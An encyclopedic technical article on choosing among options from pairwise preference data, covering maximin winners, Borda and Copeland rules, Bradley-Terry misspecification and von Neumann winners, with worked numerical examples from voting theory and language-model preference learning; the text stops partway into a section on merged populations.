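# Maximin and lower-confidence-bound choice from pairwise preferences without a reward

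## Choosing by pairwise comparison when no reward is observed

In learning from pairwise comparisons, a problem in statistics and machine learning, a learner has to choose among several options without ever seeing a score for any of them. It sees only which of two options a judge picks. The judge might be a person reading two answers from a chatbot, or a web user whose clicks favour one search ranking over another. Maximin choice is one rule for choosing from such data. It finds the lowest probability with which each option beats any single rival, and selects the option for which this probability is highest. A learner that has only estimated these probabilities from a limited number of comparisons can instead apply the rule to lower confidence bounds, which are values calculated to lie below the true probabilities with a stated probability.

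Researchers collect comparisons mainly because people are bad at giving scores. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) points out that feedback from web search users is considerably more reliable as a relative comparison than as an absolute label. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) observes that people often find it far easier to state a preference than to assign a calibrated score. If every option had an average reward, the best option would be the one with the largest average. With only pairwise comparisons, "best" is harder to define, because there may be no option that beats all the others.

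### The protocol and the preference matrix

The usual formal version of the problem is the dueling bandit, or preference-based bandit. It is a variant of the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler pulls the arm of one slot machine per round and sees the payout. With K options, a round of the dueling version goes as follows.

1. The learner picks two options, i and j. It may pick the same option twice.
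2. Option i wins with probability P(i,j), and otherwise j wins.
3. The learner sees the winner and nothing else. There is no margin of victory and no score.
4. The next round begins with the same probabilities, whatever happened before.

The win probabilities P(i,j) form the preference matrix P, which the learner does not know at the start. Since one of the two must win, P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1, and P(i,i) = 1/2. Real judges sometimes declare a tie. One remedy is to give each side half a point, which on average is the same as tossing a coin to pick the winner; it is described in the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018). Dudík and colleagues write the same matrix on a scale from −1 to +1, so a win probability of 0.65 becomes 0.30.

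The natural estimate of P(i,j) is the share of their duels that i has won, with an interval around it. How wide the interval is matters a good deal. If i wins 65 of 100 duels, the standard Hoeffding bound gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.79, just enough to conclude that i is the favourite. For an observed share of 0.52 the same conclusion takes about 4,600 duels. (This arithmetic assumes that somebody fixed the number of duels in advance. A bandit learner decides whom to compare in the light of earlier results, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues warn that the plain winning share may then be biased.)

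A learner can randomize over options instead of choosing one. Here, a policy is a probability distribution π over the options, and its win probability against another policy π′ is the average of P(i,j) when i is drawn from π and j from π′. In work on language models, the options are responses to a prompt, and a policy assigns such a distribution to every prompt. Policies can beat one another in a cycle even when the options themselves are fully ordered. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, where the options are the integers from 1 to 9 and the larger number always wins. One policy draws evenly from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

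### How consistent people produce a cycle

The same thing can happen to the options themselves when the judge is a random member of a population. Suppose there are three options, and 40% of people rank them A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Each person answers every question according to their own ranking.

The probability that one option beats another is the total share of the groups that rank it higher. The 40% and 25% groups rank A above B, so P(A,B) = 0.65. Only the 40% group ranks A above C, so P(A,C) = 0.40. The 40% and 35% groups rank B above C, so P(B,C) = 0.75. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the last with probability 0.60. This cycle is Condorcet's paradox, known since 1785. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, work through these three rankings with arbitrary shares, and the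 cycle appears whenever every group is smaller than half the population.

| Row option's win probability | against A | against B | against C | Borda score | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.525 | 1 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.550 | 1 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.425 | 1 |

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option with probability above 1/2. When one exists, it is hard to justify choosing anything else, and most early dueling-bandit algorithms assume there is one. This table has no Condorcet winner. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) report that such tables arise regularly in information-retrieval data, and they warn that an algorithm that looks for a Condorcet winner may fail to reach a decision on them even after many comparisons.

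Two substitutes come from voting theory. An option's Borda score is its average win probability against the other options. B has the highest, at (0.35 + 0.75)/2 = 0.55. Some definitions also include the option's duel with itself in the average, which changes the scores but not their order. The Copeland score counts how many rivals an option beats. Here each option beats one, so they all tie.

Both scores have a further weakness, which Dudík and colleagues raise: adding identical copies of an option can change the winner. Suppose a second copy of B is added to the three-group table and no one's opinion changes. A now has two rivals that it beats with probability 0.65, so its Borda score rises to 0.567. B only draws with its copy, so its score falls to 0.533 and A overtakes it. A also becomes the sole Copeland winner, with two victories against one for each other option. This matters in practice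 because a set of candidate responses or search policies may well contain near-duplicates.

The choice of winner also determines what counts as a mistake. Regret is the learner's total shortfall against a benchmark over all rounds. Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the common definition for a Condorcet winner w, in which a duel between i and j adds the average of P(w,i) − 1/2 and P(w,j) − 1/2 to the regret. A duel adds zero only if the learner plays w against itself, which gives it no new information. Zoghi and colleagues use a Copeland winner instead. They divide each Copeland score by K − 1 and define a duel's regret as twice the top score minus the scores of the two options played. Dudík and colleagues measure regret by how well the single best rival would have done, over all the rounds, against the options the learner played.

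A regret bound means little without its benchmark, because the same choices can have zero regret under one of these benchmarks and high regret under another. A learner that plays A against A for 1,000 rounds of the three-group problem has zero Copeland regret, because all three options tie. Its regret by the definition of Dudík and colleagues is 200, because C beats A by 0.20 on their scale in every round.

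### Why no utility can reproduce the table

A common way out is to assume that the cycle cannot occur. The Bradley-Terry model, which *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) traces to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952, gives each option a hidden utility u and sets

P(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(i) − u(j)))).

Two options with equal utilities each win with probability 1/2, and as the gap between utilities grows, so does the chance that the option with higher utility wins. The formula uses only differences in utility, so adding 10 to every utility leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine utilities only up to an additive constant, and any statement about an absolute level of reward needs a baseline.

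If the model holds and one option has the highest utility, that option is the Condorcet, Borda and Copeland winner. This agreement depends on the learner being free to choose that option. Munos and colleagues construct a table that fits the model perfectly, with utilities 0, log 9 and log 2, and allow only policies that play the worst option exactly twice as often as the best. The policy with the highest expected utility then loses to the policy that always plays the middle option, which wins with probability 50/99.

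The model cannot reproduce the preferences in the three-group table. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the utilities would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. The same contradiction arises with any formula, logistic or not, that makes the option with the higher utility the favourite.

The model can fail even without a cycle. According to Pukdee and colleagues, it holds if and only if the odds P(i,j)/P(j,i) equal a ratio h(i)/h(j), where h assigns one positive number to each option. The h's then cancel around any loop, so the product of the odds must be 1. In the three-group table the product is (65/35) × (75/25) × (60/40), or about 8.4. Under the model, the results of A against B and of B against C would force P(A,C) to be 0.85, but the true value is 0.40. If the true value were 0.70, there would be no cycle and A would be a Condorcet winner, but the model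 would still be wrong. This is the normal case because the model has fewer free numbers than the table. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that a table on n options has n(n−1)/2 free entries, while the model has n − 1 free utilities. For 100 options, that means 4,950 entries and 99 utilities.

### The fitted utility depends on the pairs in the data

An analyst can still fit utilities, and the software will return an answer. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the standard maximum-likelihood fit minimizes the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of distance between distributions) between true and fitted win probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. These weights are harmless if the model is correct, because one set of utilities then fits every pair, but if the model is wrong, they determine which pairs the fit gets right.

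The extreme case is a data set that omits one pair. With only A–B and B–C comparisons, the fit gives u(A) > u(B) > u(C), so A ranks first. With only B–C and C–A comparisons, B ranks first, and with only C–A and A–B comparisons, C does. Pásztor and colleagues make this argument but mistakenly write that A beats B and B beats C "for all annotators". Their table supports this only for majorities, since the group that ranks B, C, A prefers B to A, and the group that ranks C, A, B prefers C to B. The argument still holds because the fit needs only the majorities.

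Leaving out a pair is not necessary either. Suppose both options in every comparison come independently from the same distribution π. By setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero, Munos and colleagues show that, at the best fit, each option's fitted win rate against π equals its true one. A higher utility means a higher fitted win rate, so the fitted utilities rank the options by how often they beat the options that happened to be in the data.

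*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with uniform sampling and in the limit of unlimited data, this is the Borda ranking. B therefore comes first in the example. The fitted win probabilities are about 0.48 for A over B, 0.57 for A over C and 0.58 for B over C, so the wrong option is ahead in two of the three pairs. Changing the sampling can change the ranking even when the population stays the same. If B makes up half of the options in the data and A and C a quarter each, A comes first, with a win rate of 0.55 against B's 0.525. This is the same problem as with copies, because doubling B's share has the same effect as listing it twice. If A makes up 70% and the others 15% each, C comes first.

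B seems a reasonable choice, and a designer who wants the Borda winner can sample pairs uniformly. But the comparisons for a language model usually come from responses that an earlier model produced, so the kinds of responses that model tends to produce help determine which response counts as best. A table of separate win probabilities largely avoids this problem because the estimate for one pair does not depend on how often other pairs were compared, though the table provides no information about a pair that was never compared.

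### What the learner may not know

The learner may not know the entries of P, and it may also not know whether P comes from a hidden utility. These two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies.

More duels reduce uncertainty about the entries of the preference matrix, though slowly where a pair is close to even. They do not necessarily show whether a utility exists. A learner that has compared A with B and B with C a million times each will find that the Bradley-Terry model fits its data perfectly. The model will predict that A beats C with probability 0.85, and if that is wrong, only comparing A with C can correct it. But if the model is true, duels between A and B and between B and C are also evidence about A against C. A learner that does not assume a utility cannot use this evidence, and so needs many more comparisons when there are many options.

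Suppose a learner knows every entry of the three-group table and must give one response to a random member of the population. Which response should it give, and would it do better to randomize? What should it choose if it has good reason to believe a utility exists but has seen only forty comparisons? What should it choose if it has only the forty comparisons, without that reason to believe in a utility?

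## The maximin winner: the best guarantee a single response can give

A learner that knows the whole three-group table but may give only one response can find the smallest number in each row. A does worst against C, winning with probability 0.40. B does worst against A, at 0.35, and C does worst against B, at 0.25. A has the highest of these minimums, so it is the maximin winner. At least 40% of people will pick A, whichever rival they see next to it.

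In general, the worst-case win probability of option i is

w(i) = min over all j of P(i,j),

where the minimum includes the duel of i with itself. A maximin winner is an option with the largest w(i), and the pure maximin value v is the size of that largest w(i). ("Pure" is the game theorist's word for a choice without randomization.) The three-group table has v = 0.40. The Borda rule chose B from the same table, because B beats C so often that its average stays high despite the loss to A. A minimum allows no such compensation.

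We can also find the maximin winner by raising the threshold for what counts as a defeat. Suppose a defeat counts only if the rival wins with probability at least t. When t is just above 1/2, every option in the table has at least one defeat. Once t passes 0.60, C's win over A stops counting and A has no defeats left. B has none left only when t passes 0.65, and C when t passes 0.75. The maximin winner is the first option with no defeats as t rises, which happens when t passes 1 − v. Economists who study supermajority voting usually state their theorems in terms of this threshold.

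### Where the rule comes from, and its namesakes

The rule comes from voting theory, where it is called minimax or the Simpson-Kramer rule. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, credits Simpson (1969) and Kramer (1977) with inventing it independently. Kramer (1977), in *A dynamical model of political equilibrium*, studied competing parties that repeatedly propose whatever platform wins the most votes. In his spatial model, the proposals converge to the set of maximin winners. Darlington writes that the rule attracted little praise for decades, but in 2017 the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, which has run over 13,000 private elections and polls, made it the default.

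"Minimax" and "maximin" describe the same choice here. Since P(j,i) = 1 − P(i,j), the option with the smallest maximum loss also has the largest minimum win probability. The two can differ when there are ties. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) scores an option by the smallest number of voters who prefer it to any one rival, so ties add nothing. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, use the margin between the two sides, which gives the same order as a win probability that counts each tie as half a point. Suppose that, among 100 people, A loses to C by 34 to 30 with 36 ties, B loses to A by 55 to 45, and C loses to B by 65 to 35. B wins if only supporters count, with a minimum score of 45, but A wins if ties count as half a point, with a minimum score of 0.48.

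Machine-learning papers also use the name for something else. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) cites Simpson and Kramer for its "Minimax Winner", but defines it as a distribution over options, which is the von Neumann winner. Its guarantee differs from that of the best single response and is often higher.

Two other rules are also called "maximin" but consider a different worst case. One picks the response that is best for the worst-off group of users. The maximin winner doesn't protect groups in this way, because the rule uses only the matrix P, which doesn't record who prefers what. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that most of the methods they survey also take only these pairwise shares as input. Suppose 51% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z and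 the other 49% rank them Z, Y, X. Then X is the maximin winner because it beats both rivals with probability 0.51, even though almost half the population ranks it last. A rule that protects the worst-off group might choose Y, which nobody ranks last.

The other method called maximin fits several reward models to the same data and selects the response whose lowest predicted reward is highest. Its worst case is taken over possible errors in the fitted reward, so it assumes that a hidden utility exists. The maximin winner needs no utility, and its worst case is taken over rival responses. This worst case remains even when the learner knows every entry of P.

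Pásztor and colleagues describe a game in which a Leader gives a response and a Follower answers with the rival most likely to beat it. Since the Follower sees the actual response before choosing, the Leader gains nothing by randomizing, and its best move is the maximin winner. For three groups whose majority preferences form a cycle, they find that the Leader should give the largest group's favourite response. In such a cycle, each response has one rival that it beats only among the group that ranks it first, so the row minima in the three-group table equal the group sizes.

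### How high and how low the value can be

Every row of P contains P(i,i) = 1/2, so neither w(i) nor v can exceed 1/2. An option has w(i) = 1/2 exactly when no entry in its row is below 1/2, meaning that it loses to no other option. So v = 1/2 exactly when such an option exists. A Condorcet winner is such an option, and it is the only maximin winner because every other option loses to it.

Voting theorists usually leave the duel of i with itself out of the minimum, which gives a Condorcet winner a score above 1/2. This never changes who wins, because two options that never lose must draw with each other, so both score 1/2 under either convention.

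A value below 1/2 also rules out a hidden utility, because the option with the highest utility would lose to none.

Holliday and Pacuit point out that the size of the shortfall determines how many additional voters an option would need to become a Condorcet winner, and that a maximin winner needs the fewest. In a population of n people, option i needs more than n(1 − 2w(i)) newcomers who rank it first. If the three-group population has 100 people, A loses to C by 40 to 60, and 21 newcomers would turn that into 61 to 60. B would need 31 newcomers and C would need 51.

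At the other extreme, v can be zero. Suppose a single judge always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, as in rock, paper, scissors. Each row then contains a zero, so no single response has any guarantee.

People with consistent rankings cannot produce that table. Suppose each person ranks the same m options from best to worst without ties, and P(i,j) is the share who rank i above j. Each person has one first choice, so some option is the first choice of at least 1/m of the people. Those people prefer it to every rival, so its worst-case win probability, and therefore v, is at least 1/m.

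No better bound holds for all populations. Suppose a population has m equal groups. The first ranks the options 1, 2, 3, …, m, the second ranks them 2, 3, …, m, 1, and each later group moves the previous group's first option to the end. Only the second group prefers option 2 to option 1, so option 2 beats option 1 with probability 1/m. Similarly, every later option beats the one before it with probability 1/m, and option 1 beats option m with probability 1/m, so v = 1/m. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, states the result as a threshold on votes. Whatever the n people's rankings, there is an option to which no other option is preferred by d or more people, exactly when d exceeds n(m − 1)/m.

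There is a quick check on whether the bound can apply. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three claims "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So in any population of such people, the probabilities P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(C,A) add up to at most 2. In the three-group table they add up to exactly 2, and in rock, paper, scissors to 3. A sum clearly above 2 means that the judges are not all ranking consistently, and then the 1/m bound has no force. (A sum of 2 or less proves little by itself.)

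The bound is 0.33 with three options. With a thousand it is 0.001, which guarantees almost nothing, and a prompt has far more than a thousand possible responses.

### Better bounds when options lie in a space

A bound that does not shrink as the number of options grows requires some structure in people's preferences. In a spatial model, each option is a point in k dimensions, which for written answers might be length and formality. In the simplest version, each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two options is closer to it.

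Greenberg's main theorem covers a broader class of preferences. He assumes that the options fill a compact convex set of dimension k (closed, bounded, and containing every blend of any two of its points). Each person's preferences must be continuous and convex, meaning that nobody likes a blend of two options less than the worse of the two. Every population of n people is then guaranteed to have an option that no other option beats with d or more votes exactly when d exceeds nk/(k + 1). Leaving ties aside, v is therefore at least 1/(k + 1). This bound is 1/2 on a line, 1/3 in a plane and 1/4 in three dimensions, however many options there are.

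A triangle shows why the guarantee in the plane can't be more than 1/3. Suppose equal groups of people are at the three corners of an equilateral triangle, and every point of the triangle is an option. Any option lies off at least one side. Moving it slightly, straight towards that side, brings it closer to the groups at both ends of the side, so two thirds of the people prefer the new position. The centre achieves 1/3, because people prefer it to a rival when they are on its side of the line midway between the two, and at least one corner is always on that side.

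The value is higher if people's views are spread out. Without restrictions on preferences, cycles can survive under any voting rule short of unanimity. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, prove that a 64% majority rule eliminates all cycles under one restriction on individual preferences and another on how those preferences are distributed over the population. Their later paper, *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991), shows a similar result under considerably weaker conditions. No rival can win 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite option, so that option's worst-case win probability is at least about 0.36 in any number of dimensions.

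The figure of 64% is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, rounded up. The reason is easiest to see when ideal points are spread evenly over a convex region in k dimensions and people prefer the nearer option. If one option is at the region's centre of gravity, a flat cut midway between it and a rival separates the people who prefer each. By Grünbaum's inequality, any flat cut through the centre of gravity leaves at least (k/(k + 1))^k of the region on each side. The midway cut is closer to the rival, so the side containing the centre of gravity is larger still. As k grows, the bound falls towards 1/e, about 0.368, but never goes below it, so at most 1 − 1/e of people prefer the rival.

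| Dimensions k | Guaranteed value for any population (Greenberg) | Guaranteed value with ideal points spread evenly over a convex region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.422 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.386 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.370 |

The three groups at the corners of the triangle have a value of 1/3, which is lower than Caplin and Nalebuff's bound because people are not spread over the region between the corners. A sharply polarized population has only Greenberg's guarantee, which is weak when there are many dimensions.

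Both theorems also assume that the learner can choose any point in the space. If it must choose from ten candidate responses, the mean voter's favourite may well not be among them, and the guarantee drops back to the general 1/10. Convexity is also a demanding assumption for text. When some people want a plain yes and others a plain no, an answer halfway between may please neither side. The theorems do not apply in that case.

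### What errors in the table do to the choice

So far the learner has known P exactly. Suppose instead that it has a table P̂ in which every entry is within e of the true one. It computes each option's worst-case win probability in that table, ŵ(i) = min over j of P̂(i,j), and selects the option î with the highest value. How much lower can î's true worst-case win probability be than the maximin winner's?

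If every number in a row moves by at most e, the smallest number in the row also moves by at most e. So ŵ(i) is within e of w(i) for every option. Let i* be the true maximin winner. Then

w(î) ≥ ŵ(î) − e ≥ ŵ(i*) − e ≥ w(i*) − 2e.

The middle step holds because î has the highest score in the learner's table. The selected option's true worst case is therefore within 2e of the best possible. The computed value, max over i of ŵ(i), is within e of v.

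The choice of winner is less stable. In the three-group table, A leads B by 0.40 to 0.35. If the learner estimates A's chance against C as 0.37 and B's chance against A as 0.38, each estimate is off by only 0.03, but the learner selects B. Its true worst-case chance is then 0.05 lower than with A, which is within the bound of 0.06. If every error were below 0.025, it would always select A. The learner can also check its choice using its own table. If the leader's computed score is more than 2e above every other score, the leader is the true maximin winner.

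The bound covers only worst-case win probability. Two very different responses can have nearly the same worst case, so a small change in the data may switch the choice from one to the other, and the new choice may have a much lower average win probability. The next example includes such a switch.

### An option that loses to every rival can win

The case for maximin is strong when there are three options. Holliday and Pacuit start from May's 1952 theorem, which shows that majority voting is the only rule for two options that treats voters equally, treats options equally and responds when voters change their minds. They add two main requirements, positive involvement and protection against spoilers. Positive involvement means that a winning option should still win if a new voter who ranks it first joins. Protection against spoilers means that if an option would be the sole winner without a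 certain rival, and beats that rival head to head, adding the rival should not make it lose unless the rival wins. Any voting method that meets these requirements and two less controversial technical conditions must choose among the maximin winners in every three-option election.

The rule satisfies both requirements with any number of options. A new voter who ranks the winner first reduces its largest losing margin by one vote, and no other option's largest losing margin can fall by more than one. As for spoilers, a new option that loses to the current winner does not lower the winner's worst case and cannot raise any other option's, so only the new option itself could overtake the winner.

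The main objection can arise when there is a fourth option. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Suppose also that 45% of people rank a fourth option, D, first and the other 55% rank it last, independently of how they rank A, B and C. A population of 60 can produce these probabilities. Twenty people hold each of the cyclic rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and in each group 9 people rank D first and 11 rank it last.

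| Row option's win probability | against A | against B | against C | against D | Worst case | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.517 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.517 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.517 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.450 |

D is the maximin winner even though it loses to every other option, which makes it a Condorcet loser. This could not happen with only three options. If one of the three loses to both others, whichever of those two beats or ties the other does not lose to any option, so its worst case is 1/2.

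The choice of D also depends on how many options of the other kind are on the list. If A and D were the only options, A would win, 55 to 45. Adding B and C makes D win, although nobody ranks D between any two of A, B and C. Voting theorists call such options clones. Holliday and Pacuit's earlier *Split Cycle* (2020) states that the rule fails independence of clones and can choose a Condorcet loser.

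Exact copies do no harm here, unlike under the Borda and Copeland rules. A copy of B only repeats numbers already in the table, so no row minimum changes. Near-copies are also harmless if judges split about evenly between them. Halpern and colleagues note that annotators' preferences among paraphrases of one answer may be minor, but a comparison does not record how much a person cares. A, B and C could be the same answer in three wordings, and D a different answer. If people divide equally among the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, each wording loses one duel by two to one, even though nobody minds much which wording they get. The learner then switches to D, the answer that 55% of people like least.

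If the win probability within the cycle is c instead of 2/3, the worst case of A, B and C is 1 − c, and D becomes the maximin winner once c passes 0.55. The learner selects one of the three wordings at c = 0.549 and D at c = 0.551. The worst-case win probability of its choice hardly changes, as the 2e bound requires, but the average against the other options falls from 0.517 to 0.45.

Defenders of the rule can answer that D is the hardest option to beat by a wide margin. No rival gets more than 55% against it, while A, B and C each have a rival that gets 67%. D would beat every rival if 7 more supporters joined the population of 60, while each of the others would need 21. If losing to every rival by one vote is worse than losing to a single rival by a landslide, it must be for some reason other than the size of the worst loss.

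How good a choice D is depends on how the rival is picked. If a competitor sees the learner's response first and then offers the best reply to it, the learner should choose D, which keeps 45% of the users against any rival. A would keep only a third, because the competitor would reply with C. If the rival is instead picked at random from the other three options, A does better, winning 51.7% of the time against D's 45%. A designer may also care about the 55% of users who rank D last, even if no rival ever appears. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda rule pushes down polarizing responses, and D is clearly polarizing.

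Darlington thinks there are good reasons to ignore all of the rule's known anomalies, and points out that every voting system has some. He ran five kinds of computer simulation to test how well voting systems pick the best winner, and minimax won all of them by wide margins. These simulations are evidence about ordinary elections, but weaker evidence about a case like D, because averaging over many elections gives little weight to a rare bad outcome. Darlington also relies on two large studies in which elections without a Condorcet winner occurred only occasionally, which matters a great deal because D can win only in such elections. Search-engine comparisons may be less favourable, since Zoghi and colleagues found that tables without a Condorcet winner arise regularly there.

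A designer who cannot accept D can remove it before applying the rule, usually by keeping only the Smith set, the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside it. Here that leaves A, B and C, and maximin can then select any of the three. The guarantee against the worst rival falls from 0.45 to 0.33, but the learner never gives a response that loses to every alternative.

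## The von Neumann winner: what randomizing adds

In the three-group population, no single response can guarantee more than a 40% chance of winning. A learner that draws its response at random can guarantee 50%. Suppose it gives A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.3. Its chance of winning is then

- against A: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.50
- against B: 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.50
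- against C: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.50

A distribution π over the options is a von Neumann winner if it beats every option with probability at least 1/2, that is, if

Σᵢ π(i) P(i,j) ≥ 1/2 for every option j.

A von Neumann winner wins at least half its duels against each single option. It therefore also wins at least half against any distribution of rivals, because its win rate against a distribution is an average of its win rates against single options.

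Dudík and colleagues chose the name "von Neumann winner" because John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) trace the idea back to Kreweras in 1965 and to Fishburn, who studied it in more detail in 1984. Voting theorists call these distributions maximal lotteries, and researchers working on language models usually call them Nash policies.

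### Why one always exists

Imagine a game between two players who each choose a distribution without seeing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is P(π,σ), the probability that a draw from its distribution π beats a draw from the second player's distribution σ. Let V be the highest payoff the first player can guarantee:

V = max over π of min over σ of P(π,σ).

The minimax theorem says that the order of the two operations makes no difference when both players can randomize, so

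V = min over σ of max over π of P(π,σ).

The right-hand side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold the first. Since P(π,σ) = 1 − P(σ,π), the two players are in identical positions, and the most the second player can guarantee itself is also V. This leaves the first player with at most 1 − V, so the right-hand side equals 1 − V. Therefore V = 1 − V, which gives V = 1/2, and any π that achieves the maximum is a von Neumann winner.

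The proof requires only that P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1 and that the list of options is finite. It doesn't require a hidden utility or consistent judges, so it also covers cycles such as rock, paper, scissors. No distribution can guarantee more than 1/2, because the rival might use the same distribution.

The options can also be whole policies. Dudík and colleagues treat each policy in an allowed class, such as all decision trees of some kind, as one option in a very large table. The same proof then shows that some distribution over these policies beats or ties every policy in the class, though a policy outside the class may still beat it.

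### Solving for it

When the table is known, a linear program finds a von Neumann winner:

maximize t, subject to Σᵢ π(i) P(i,j) ≥ t for every j, Σᵢ π(i) = 1, and π(i) ≥ 0 for every i.

The theorem gives the answer t = 1/2 in advance, so the solver only has to find probabilities that achieve it. For the three-group table, write a, b and c for the probabilities of A, B and C. Since they add up to 1, the three constraints at t = 1/2 simplify to

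c ≥ 1.5b, a ≥ (5/3)c, and b ≥ 0.4a.

Chaining the inequalities gives a ≥ (5/3)c ≥ 2.5b ≥ a. They must therefore all be equalities, so the only solution is a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.3.

In any three-option cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the winning margin in the duel between the other two. A beats B by 30 percentage points, B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 20, so the probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C. A gets the largest share because the duel between B and C has the widest margin. The learner needs some B in the mix to offset A's losses to C, but only a little, because B beats C by so much.

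These probabilities differ from the groups' sizes. A learner could instead match those sizes by picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite response, a method known as random dictatorship. It would then choose the responses with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and would win only 47% of the time against A.

There may be several von Neumann winners. If two options tie exactly, every distribution over them is one. Ties like this are rare, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) notes that the winner is always unique when an odd number of people have strict rankings. A von Neumann winner also tends to randomize over few options. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options in which, on average, fewer than four had positive probability.

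Small errors in the table weaken the guarantee only slightly. If every estimate is within e of the truth, a von Neumann winner of the estimated table still beats every option with probability at least 1/2 − e, because the error in a weighted average of entries is at most the largest error in any entry. But small errors can change the distribution itself abruptly. With two options, the von Neumann winner gives all the probability to the first option if that option wins 50.1% of duels, and none if it wins 49.9%.

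A prompt has too many possible responses to list in a linear program, so learning algorithms approximate the von Neumann winner, often by having a policy play against itself.

### The option that loses to every rival gets nothing

The maximin rule chose D in the four-option example, even though D loses to A, B and C. The von Neumann winner in that example picks A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. Against any of those three, it wins with probability (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 0.50, and against D it wins with probability 0.55.

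No other von Neumann winner can include D. If one gave D a positive probability, then in duels with the equal mix it would lose 55% of the time when it drew D and at least 50% of the time otherwise. It would therefore lose more than half of those duels, which a von Neumann winner never does. The same argument rules out every option outside the Smith set, so a designer who randomizes doesn't need to remove such options first.

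The strength of the cycle doesn't matter either. If A, B and C are three wordings of one answer, that answer gets a total probability of 1, as it would if the learner had only one wording. Unlike the maximin rule, the von Neumann winner does not switch to D at c = 0.55.

### Whether the rival comes before or after the draw

The guarantee is 0.40 without randomizing and 0.50 with it, but the two guarantees apply to different situations. The 0.50 guarantee holds when the competitor commits to its rival before seeing which response the learner drew, even if the competitor knows all the probabilities.

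Now suppose the competitor sees the response first. Whenever the learner draws option i, the competitor replies with the rival most likely to beat it, and the learner wins with probability w(i). Its overall chance of winning is

Σᵢ π(i) w(i) ≤ max over i of w(i) = v.

When a distribution is scored by averaging the worst cases of its responses, it cannot score above the pure maximin value v, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The von Neumann winner may score well below v because it gives probability to responses with a poor worst case. In the three-group example, it scores only 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.345.

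| Example and choice | Rival chosen before the draw | Rival chosen after seeing the response |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups: A alone | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Three groups: A 0.5, B 0.2, C 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.345 |
| Four options: D alone | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Four options: A, B and C a third each | 0.500 | 0.333 |

In the leader-follower game of Pásztor and colleagues, the Follower sees the Leader's response. They point out that in the standard version, the Follower sees only the policy from which the Leader's response is drawn. The Leader could then guarantee a win probability of at least 1/2 by playing a von Neumann winner.

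Which situation applies depends on how people use the responses. If two chatbots answer the same question and a user compares the answers, the von Neumann winner's guarantee holds because neither chatbot has seen the other's answer. If a second system receives the first one's answer and tries to improve on it, the maximin winner is the safer choice.

If the rival is chosen before the random draw, randomizing raises the guarantee by 1/2 − v. The gain is zero exactly when some option loses to no other, which is when v = 1/2. That option, chosen with certainty, is a von Neumann winner. If it is also a Condorcet winner, it is the only von Neumann winner, because it would beat any distribution that sometimes chose something else. If a hidden utility exists, the option with the highest utility loses to no other, so randomizing adds nothing. The gain is largest in rock, paper, scissors, where the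 guarantee rises from 0 to 1/2.

### Merged populations and cloned options

Brandl and colleagues argue for maximal lotteries without relying on a competitor. They consider rules that turn a population's rankings into a distribution over options, or a set of distributions if there are ties, and impose two main requirements.

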